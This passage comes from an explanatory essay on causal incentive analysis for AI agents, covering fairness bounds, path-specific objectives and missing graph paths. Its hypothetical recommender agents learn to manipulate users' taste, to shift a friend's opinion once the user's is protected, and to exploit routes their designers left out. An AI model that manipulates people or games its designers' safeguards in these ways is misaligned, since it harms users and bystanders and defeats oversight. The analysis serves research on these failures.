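The models have to agree on the first row because the observer has seen these patients with Z = 1. Nobody has seen the other patients with Z = 1, so the models can differ completely on the second row. An AI with model 1 would choose treatment 1, and an AI with model 2 would choose treatment 0.

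The observer can still bound the disagreement. The patients in the first row give treatment 1 a lead of 20 percentage points, and the other 60% could change this lead by up to 60 points in either direction, so the AI's model must put it between −40 and 80 points. If only 10% of patients were in the second row and the first row still gave treatment 1 a 20-point lead, the range would be 10 to 30, and the observer could rule out treatment 0.

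Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's predictions may be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, Bellot and colleagues estimate that the lower limit falls from −40 to −55 points. The AI may also pursue a proxy instead of the outcome the observer measures. If at least 90% of good measured outcomes also count as good on the proxy, the lower limit is −64. And if the AI knows that the cause of blood pressure has changed but the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

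### Perceived fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues apply the same approach to fairness. By an agent's perceived fairness, they mean what its internal model implies about a sensitive attribute. The counterfactual fairness gap for a decision d in context c is

- E[Y(d, z₁) | z₀, c] − E[Y(d) | z₀, c].

Y is the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and both averages come from the agent's internal model. For people whose attribute is z₀, the formula measures how much average utility would change if their attribute were z₁ instead and the decision stayed the same. In the paper's terms, an agent "intends" to be fair if this gap is zero for every decision and context.

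If the agent is grounded, an observer can work out the second term from the data, but the first term concerns people as they would have been with a different attribute. It could be anything from 0 to 1, so the only limits on the gap are

- −E[Y(d) | z₀, c] ≤ gap ≤ 1 − E[Y(d) | z₀, c].

For example, suppose that lending to women brings an average utility of 0.7. The agent's model might imply that lending to the same women would have brought anywhere from 0 to 1 if they had been men, so the gap is somewhere between −0.7 and 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so however long people watch the agent, they can never conclude that it intends to be unfair or that it is close to fair by this standard.

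This seems to conflict with the fairness methods in the first section, but those methods can calculate counterfactual effects from ordinary data because the analyst assumes a graph. For instance, if nothing influences both sex and the outcome, men's average outcome shows what women's would have been had they been men. To apply this argument to an agent, an observer has to assume that the agent's internal model has the same structure. Bellot and colleagues show that their ranges narrow under such assumptions, but grounding alone doesn't justify the assumptions.

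The gap concerns what the agent's model implies about the results of a single fixed decision, whereas a fairness auditor can change the recorded sex in an application and see whether the decision changes. An agent that gives everyone the same decision could therefore still have a large gap.

We can infer more about perceived harm from the agent's behaviour. Bellot and colleagues say that a decision harms somebody if a default decision would have left them better off, and they measure the expected size of this loss in the agent's model. In the medical example without the second drug, treatment 0 helps 40% of people and treatment 1 helps 60%. Treatment 1 can harm only people whom treatment 0 would have helped, so the AI's estimate of this harm can't exceed 40%. Treatment 0 must harm at least 20% of people relative to treatment 1, because the success rates differ by that much.

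These limits follow from the definition. The paper's printed formula seems to contain a slip, because it gives a minimum harm of 1 when both treatments always work and neither can harm anyone. The correct limits still support the paper's conclusion that behaviour partly determines an agent's perceived harm.

### Whether the cut is in the objective or in the model

The same uncertainty affects path-specific objectives. In the original recommender example, the inflammatory article loses 3 clicks directly and gains 8 by changing the user's taste. An agent that has learned to show the ordinary article could be either of these two.

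| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Articles change taste | Articles don't change taste |
| Objective | Clicks, except those gained through taste | All clicks |
| Value of the inflammatory article | −3 | −3 |
| Value after learning how articles really affect taste | −3 | 5 |

Agent A has the cut in its objective, and agent B has it in its world model. Both choose the ordinary article. If they then continue to learn from real users, agent B learns that articles change users' tastes and starts showing the inflammatory one.

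The proof for path-specific objectives relies on the equivalence between these two agents, because Farquhar and colleagues infer the agent's incentives from the modified graph. The two agents behave equivalently under the training objective, so their equivalence doesn't show which one training has produced.

The training score doesn't distinguish them either. It always uses the taste that the default action would have produced, so an agent's score doesn't drop if it mispredicts the taste that its own article will produce. Agent B can hold a false view of its users throughout training and still get the best possible score.

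In terms of the medical example, moving from the modified model to real users changes the mechanism behind a variable. Taste did not respond to articles in the model where the agent was optimal, but real users' taste does. An observer who knows only that the agent did well in training can't tell how it will respond to this change.

The guarantee therefore covers policies that are optimal for the modified objective. It extends to a new environment if the agent has learned that objective and still pursues it there, as agent A does. An agent could instead have learned a rule such as "avoid angry headlines", which gives the right answers in training but is unrelated to taste.

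A fair predictor with a fixed formula doesn't have this problem, because the weight on sex stays at 0 even if new applicants make the formula less accurate.

### Using the agent's model to calculate the effect

Methods for fairness and safe incentives need a causal model, and some researchers doubt that they are practical because such models are hard to build. Richens and Everitt reply that a sufficiently capable agent must already contain a causal model that could support these methods, and that people can extract it.

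To score the inflammatory article, designers need to know what taste users have after the ordinary article and how many clicks the inflammatory one gets at each level of taste. An agent with accurate transition probabilities contains both facts, so the designers could extract them instead of modelling users on their own. They could then calculate the score using the taste users would have after the ordinary article, which removes the agent's incentive to control taste. Richens and colleagues add that the agent's model becomes more accurate as the agent gets better at long tasks, where people have the most reason to worry about misbehaviour.

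But the original definition of a path-specific effect compares what the same user would do after two different articles. Nayebi shows that even exact transition probabilities don't generally determine such comparisons, unless the environment contains no randomness. An agent could pass every test in these theorems and still get these comparisons wrong, or have no answer for them.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent that can't observe part of the relevant state can't calculate the path-specific objective itself, but designers who know the hidden part can.

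The theorems also guarantee that the agent's world model is accurate only where the agent is competent. An observer who wants to learn from an agent's choices how often an article changes somebody's taste has to ask the agent to aim for a certain number of such changes, and the answer is reliable only if the agent is good at this. Designers who keep an agent from becoming good at steering people's taste also lose the guarantee that its model describes how taste changes. The check proposed by Lu and colleagues has a further drawback here because it compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability, which designers often don't know for a delicate state.

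An accurate model of how articles change taste is also what an agent needs to manipulate its users. Richens and Everitt prove that anyone with a good causal model can find good decisions for any objective that depends on the same variables. An agent that can use the model to calculate the clicks gained by changing users' taste can either exclude those clicks from its objective or maximize them. Better world models therefore make path-specific objectives easier to calculate, but they also make an agent more harmful if it has learned a different objective.

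### Whether "delicate" refers to anything in the agent

Designers choose which part of the state to call delicate. If they calculate the training score with their own simulator and variables, the label doesn't have to match anything inside the agent. It does have to match something there if they want the agent to calculate the score with its own model, or if they want to check that the agent has learned to disregard taste.

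The agent's world model can match the analyst's graph only if the agent distinguishes the cases that the designers distinguish. Nayebi proves that an agent with limited memory will make mistakes if it treats two histories alike when they call for opposite, confident predictions. So a recommender has to distinguish users who will click on an article from users who won't. But Nayebi also stresses that an agent need not make distinctions that its tasks never test.

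Consider two people who now click on the same political articles. One has held their political views for decades, and the other adopted the same views after a month of recommendations. If both respond to every article in the same way, a recommender can do its job perfectly without recording how they came to hold those views. This difference matters greatly to the designers, but if the recommender's model omits it, "views that the system has changed" refers to nothing in that model. Since the difference never affects clicks, the recommender also has no incentive to control it and no way to detect that it is causing the change.

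The agent must also separate the delicate part of the state from the rest. Nayebi shows that two agents that do well on the same tests, and record no more than the tests require, make the same distinctions, but they may encode them differently. For instance, an agent could store the sum and difference of a user's taste and loyalty. A user with taste 2 and loyalty 1 would then appear as (3, 1), which contains the same information.

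Suppose an article would raise this user's taste by 2, changing the stored pair to (5, 3). The designers mistake the first number for taste and hold it at 3. The resulting pair, (3, 3), describes a user with taste 3 and loyalty 0. Half of the change in taste still counts toward the score, so the agent can gain from it. The user's loyalty has also fallen for no reason.

Researchers can look inside the agent for a match with the analyst's graph instead of relying on the agent's behaviour. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment in which a language model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers edited a representation of the board that they had found in the model's internal activity, the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even for positions unlike those in training. The researchers' label for each square therefore matched something the model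 used to make its predictions.

A similar test for a recommender would edit what seems to be its representation of a user's taste. The predicted clicks should then change as they would for a user whose taste had really changed, while predictions that depend only on loyalty should stay the same. An agent like A in the table above should predict these extra clicks and still give the inflammatory article no credit for them.

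This test would be harder to run than the one for Othello, where researchers can check the representation they find against the actual board. There is no agreed record of a person's taste or political opinions to check against. Richens and colleagues also warn that when researchers train a tool to find a concept they chose in advance, it may be unclear whether the knowledge is in the agent or in the tool. The designers may therefore find their own idea of "taste" in an agent that divides up its users in some other way.

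## Actions that open paths missing from the graph

The designers of a recommender try to protect a user's taste by removing the arrows through which articles change it, but they can only remove arrows that they drew. Fairness analysts also work with graphs that may be wrong. However, a recommender that tries thousands of actions may find a route its designers left out, while a hiring dataset involves no such search.

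### Values, responses and new dependences

"Reshaping causal structure" can mean several things. In the original recommender example, A = 1 is an inflammatory article, the user's taste is Z = 2A + noise, and the number of clicks is U = −3A + 4Z + noise.

- The agent can change a value. It shows the inflammatory article and the taste rises by 2, while both equations stay the same.
- The agent can change a response. It first shows a flattering article (B = 1) that makes the user easier to influence, so that Z = 2A + 2AB + noise. The inflammatory article now raises the taste by 4.
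- The agent can create a dependence. It gets the user's friend to join the service, and the friend starts sending the user links. Clicks now depend on the friend's opinion, which appears in neither equation.

A changed value causes no difficulty, because the graph has an arrow from the article to the taste and the designers can cut it. A changed response is no harder to handle if the graph also has an arrow from the flattering article to the taste, because the designers then replace all of Z, including the 2AB, with its default value. If that arrow is missing, the changed response is a new dependence, because the taste depends on something the graph doesn't connect to it.

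Only a new dependence can defeat the cut, since the graph has no arrow to remove. But the agent may gain nothing from a path into the taste that the graph omits, because the objective proposed by Farquhar and colleagues supplies the value of Z from outside, however many paths lead to it. The agent can still gain from a path that bypasses the taste, as the friend's links do, or from one that leads to the default value.

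For example, suppose the designers estimate the default taste from a comparison group that sees only ordinary articles. If users who read inflammatory articles talk to people in this group and raise the group's taste by 1 unit, the inflammatory article scores −3 + 4 × 1 = 1. The ordinary article scores 0, so the agent shows the inflammatory one.

*Systems with Switching Causal Relations* (Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues, 2024) offers a formal theory of changes in causal structure. In one of its examples, one agent follows another. An ordinary causal graph has an arrow from the leader's position to the follower's, which makes the leader the cause. But the arrow exists only because of the follower's policy and would vanish if the follower stood still, so Willig and colleagues treat the policy as the cause of the arrow.

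An action can also change the structure without changing any outcome. In another of their examples, two locks hold a door shut. Opening one leaves the door shut, so the action has no effect under a standard counterfactual comparison. But afterwards only the other lock keeps the door shut.

### Whether a complete graph solves the problem

A defender of causal graphs can reply that nothing new has happened in any of these cases. Let L be 1 if the friend has joined the service and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 if the recommender has changed the friend's opinion. If good service earns 5 clicks, the full equation might be

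- U = 5 + 3LF + noise.

While L is 0, the data show no link between the friend's opinion and the clicks. The link appears when the friend joins, but the equation doesn't change, so a complete graph would have contained the arrow from F to U from the start.

Research on changing graphs partly supports this reply. Willig and colleagues show that when an outside condition determines which causal relations hold, an ordinary model can represent the system by including that condition as a variable. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) uses a collection of smaller graphs, and the current state of the environment determines which one applies. The paper assumes that the collection as a whole never changes.

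Willig and colleagues think some systems don't reduce to this form. Their example is a model of stress on a scale from 0 to 1, in which low stress fades and high stress reinforces itself. By their equations, stress of 0.4 falls to about 0.14 at the next step, while stress of 0.6 rises to about 0.74. A single outside stressor can push somebody from fading stress into self-reinforcing stress, which continues after the stressor has gone. The same equations govern both courses, so nobody can switch between them by replacing an equation.

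However, this example also supports the reply when the objective is path-specific. The behaviour changes sharply, but the model already has an arrow from the stressor to the stress, and a designer can cut that arrow.

The reply is therefore sound in principle. A designer can even avoid missing any arrow between known variables by connecting each variable to all later ones. The general graph used by Farquhar and colleagues comes close to this. If the robust part, S, contains everything that isn't labelled delicate, it already includes the friend. But the objective then counts every click gained through the friend, because the designer hasn't labelled the friend as delicate.

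Somebody has to think of the friend before they can add the label. Farquhar and colleagues list finding the graph and deciding what is delicate among the unsolved difficulties of their method. Similarly, designers who assume their agents are isolated from each other won't think to include messages between them.

Data may not reveal the missing route either. Willig and colleagues tested an algorithm that estimates how many different linear relations connect two variables. They gave it 100 datasets for each number of relations, with 500 data points per relation. With two relations, it was right in 54 datasets and gave no answer in 41. With four, it was right in 7 and gave no answer in 92. All these relations were active in the data, but there is no data on a route that no action has yet opened.

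### Mechanisms as variables

We can extend the reply by drawing the causal mechanisms as variables too. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) does this with mechanised graphs, which give every variable a second node for the rule that produces it. This node is the agent's decision rule if the variable is a decision, and otherwise contains the parameters of the variable's distribution, such as the 2 in the equation for taste. Arrows between these nodes show which rules depend on which. For example, a firm's hiring rule may depend on how common hard-working applicants are.

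*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses similar graphs to identify agents, which it defines as systems that would choose by a different policy if their actions had different effects. In its simplest example, a mouse on ice chooses between a left square and a right square. It reaches the chosen square with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that chooses right finds it 70% of the time. If the mouse instead slipped with probability 0.75, choosing left would be better, and a mouse that knew this would switch. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the ice's mechanism to the mouse's decision rule.

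Neither version lets an action change a mechanism. In the graphs of Hammond and colleagues, the added arrows between mechanisms lead only into decision rules, and the game fixes the parameters of everything else. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm for discovering a graph returns an error if it finds an arrow from an ordinary variable, such as an action, into a mechanism. To show in the graph that a flattering article makes a user easier to influence, a designer has to turn the 2 into an ordinary variable called "suggestibility". This variable has its own mechanism, and the designer then has to ask what could change that mechanism.

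Mechanised graphs can still show paths that an ordinary graph omits. Kenton and colleagues reconsider the proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks that a frozen user model predicts. The ordinary graph has no path from the article through the user's changed opinion to the predicted clicks, even if the designers fitted the model to users whom earlier recommendations had influenced.

Suppose one inflammatory article shifts taste by k units. A model fitted to influenced users predicts −3 + 4k clicks for that article, so the recommender shows it whenever k is above 0.75. The recommender's policy depends on how easily people are influenced, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. A model that correctly predicts the clicks of uninfluenced users predicts −3 for any k.

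The ordinary graph is the same for both models, so designers can't tell from it which one they have. Kenton and colleagues conclude that people can trust an incentive analysis based on such a graph only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows. They list path-specific objectives among the applications this doubt affects, but note that Farquhar and colleagues describe another way to obtain the predictions.

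Paths missing from the graph can also arise when agents adapt to each other. In an example from the same paper, one agent's action has no path to its own utility, but a second agent adapts to the first agent's decision rule, and the second agent's action affects the first agent's utility. Similarly, a recommender that reliably promotes angry headlines may lead publishers to write more of them, even if no single recommendation has this effect.

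A path-specific score for one action holds the later policy fixed, so teaching the publishers does not raise the score. Another part of the training could still reward the teaching, for instance by copying whichever policies earn the most clicks over several months. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would learn to use this route.

Designers can also miss an incentive by failing to draw part of their system as an agent. Many reinforcement learning systems combine a critic, which estimates the reward for each action, with an actor, which uses those estimates to choose actions. If a graph represents only the critic as an agent, with accurate estimates as its goal, the analysis shows no incentive to influence the reward, even though the whole system is trained to influence it. A coarser graph that treats the two components as one agent shows the incentive.

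### The user's friend

Suppose the friend has already joined the service and the designers have labeled only the user's opinion as delicate. The default action is to recommend nothing, which earns no clicks and affects neither person's opinion. The recommender has three options.

| Option | Clicks from service | Clicks through the user's opinion | Clicks through the friend's opinion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
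| Good service | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Worse service that changes the user's opinion | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Good service that also changes the friend's opinion | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The friend's new opinion leads to more shared links, which the user opens without changing their own opinion. An agent that maximizes clicks chooses the second option and leaves the friend alone. Once the designers protect the user's opinion, the three options score 5, 4 and 8, so the agent changes the friend's opinion instead.

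In this example, the safeguard protects the user but harms the friend. As proved, no option gains anything through the user's opinion. But the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the friend's opinion, because it would earn 5 clicks instead of 8 if that opinion stayed as it would be under good service alone.

Farquhar and colleagues also left loyalty unprotected in their simulation, but they did so on purpose, whereas the recommender's designers didn't think of the friend.

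The incentive also depends on whether the agent learns from simulated or real clicks. In a simulator that leaves out the friend, good service scores 5 whether or not it would change the friend's opinion, so training doesn't reward the agent for changing it. An agent that learns from real clicks receives the extra 3 even if no graph includes the friend.

The designers could label the friend's opinion delicate too. Good service then scores 5 whether or not the friend's opinion changes, so the agent has no reason to cause or avoid the change. The label may also remove credit for something the designers want, such as the friend recommending the service because it is good.

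They could instead allow clicks gained directly through the friend but exclude the friend's influence on the user's opinion. If the friend also discusses politics with the user, the friend's opinion becomes a new recanting witness, because computing the score requires its changed value for the links and its default value for the conversations. The same choice arises for each of the friend's own friends.

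### Wrong graphs in fairness research

Fairness analysts can miss paths too. Suppose a company removes sex and the test score from its rating model but keeps the applicant's hobbies, which its graph treats as unrelated to sex. If men more often have the hobbies that the model rewards, the hobbies act as a proxy for sex, which still affects the rating through a path missing from the graph. Like the friend, the hobbies carry an influence that the designers' label didn't cover.

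*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) states that all the causal fairness criteria proposed so far assume a known causal structure. The most common untestable assumption is that no hidden common causes connect the variables. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019) presents tools for estimating how much a given amount of hidden confounding could worsen counterfactual fairness. Even with a lot of confounding, fairness worsened less for predictors trained to be counterfactually fair than for standard predictors, including those that left out the protected attribute.

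*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) extends this approach to path-specific effects. For example, a model that predicts prison sentences may lack data on a defendant's housing or family background. The analyst chooses a limit on how strongly these hidden factors could distort the estimates. The method then calculates the largest and smallest path-specific effects consistent with that limit, and trains the predictor to keep even the worst of them below a chosen threshold.

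They compared three predictors on artificial data in which a hidden variable affects both the sensitive attribute and the outcome. The table shows the average lower and upper bounds from five runs. A fair predictor's effects should be close to zero.

| Training method | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if there are no hidden common causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
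| Fair in the worst case within the limit | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The size of the second predictor's direct effect is uncertain because it varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The bounds contain the true effect only if the analyst's limit is high enough. On data from American prison inmates, the standard model tended to predict much longer sentences for non-white drug offenders, while the worst-case method of Schröder and colleagues predicted similar sentences across groups. Nobody knows the true effects in that data, so this result can't show how accurate the bounds were.

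In these studies, the hidden causes exist regardless of what the predictor does. Training can still exploit them, much as the test score gained weight when the company dropped sex from its model. But a predictor can exploit only relations already in its data, so an analyst can check that data for signs of the problem, whereas an agent can create relations that its training data never contained. Performative prediction is an intermediate case, because a deployed model changes the data it later receives.

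### How optimisation selects errors

Suppose a recommender can choose among 1,000 articles. The designers' score is right for 999 of them, the best of which is worth 5 clicks. The remaining article is worth 3 clicks by the designers' standards, but it gains another 3 by changing the friend's opinion. The average error across all articles is 0.003 clicks, which an auditor could easily dismiss. But the agent chooses this article every time because it scores 6, so the error in the agent's choices is 3 clicks.

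The problem doesn't depend on a missing path that always raises the score. Let v be an action's true value and e the error in its score, so that the score is s = v + e. Suppose the errors average zero for every action. If the agent picks the action with the highest score, then

- E[s of the chosen action] ≥ the highest v among all actions ≥ E[v of the chosen action].

The first inequality holds because the average of the highest score is at least as high as any single action's average score. The second holds because no choice can be worth more than the best action. So the chosen action's score is, on average, either correct or too high. Decision analysts call this overestimation the optimizer's curse.

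For example, suppose two actions are both worth 5, and each score is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, independently of the other. The higher score is 6 three times out of four and 4 otherwise, so it averages 5.5. With ten such actions, the highest score averages almost 6. Adding options makes the highest score overestimate the action's value by more on average, even though each individual score is as accurate as before.

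Errors from missing paths needn't average out to zero. If an article annoys the friend and loses clicks through a path outside the graph, an agent that learns from real clicks will tend to avoid that article. The missing paths that shape the agent's behaviour are therefore mostly those that increase clicks.

A limit on the average error might satisfy a fairness auditor but gives little protection here. The designers need a limit that holds for every action. If no score is wrong by more than b in either direction, the agent's choice can be worth at most 2b less than the best action. But this limits only the loss as the designers measure it, not the harm to the friend, and the limit b must hold even for actions that nobody has tried.

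A missing path that earns clicks at least leaves evidence in the click count. If the designers' simulator predicts 5 clicks and real users click 8 times, the other 3 come from something the simulator leaves out or gets wrong. The designers would still have to find out whether the extra clicks came from the friend or from users who liked the articles more than expected.
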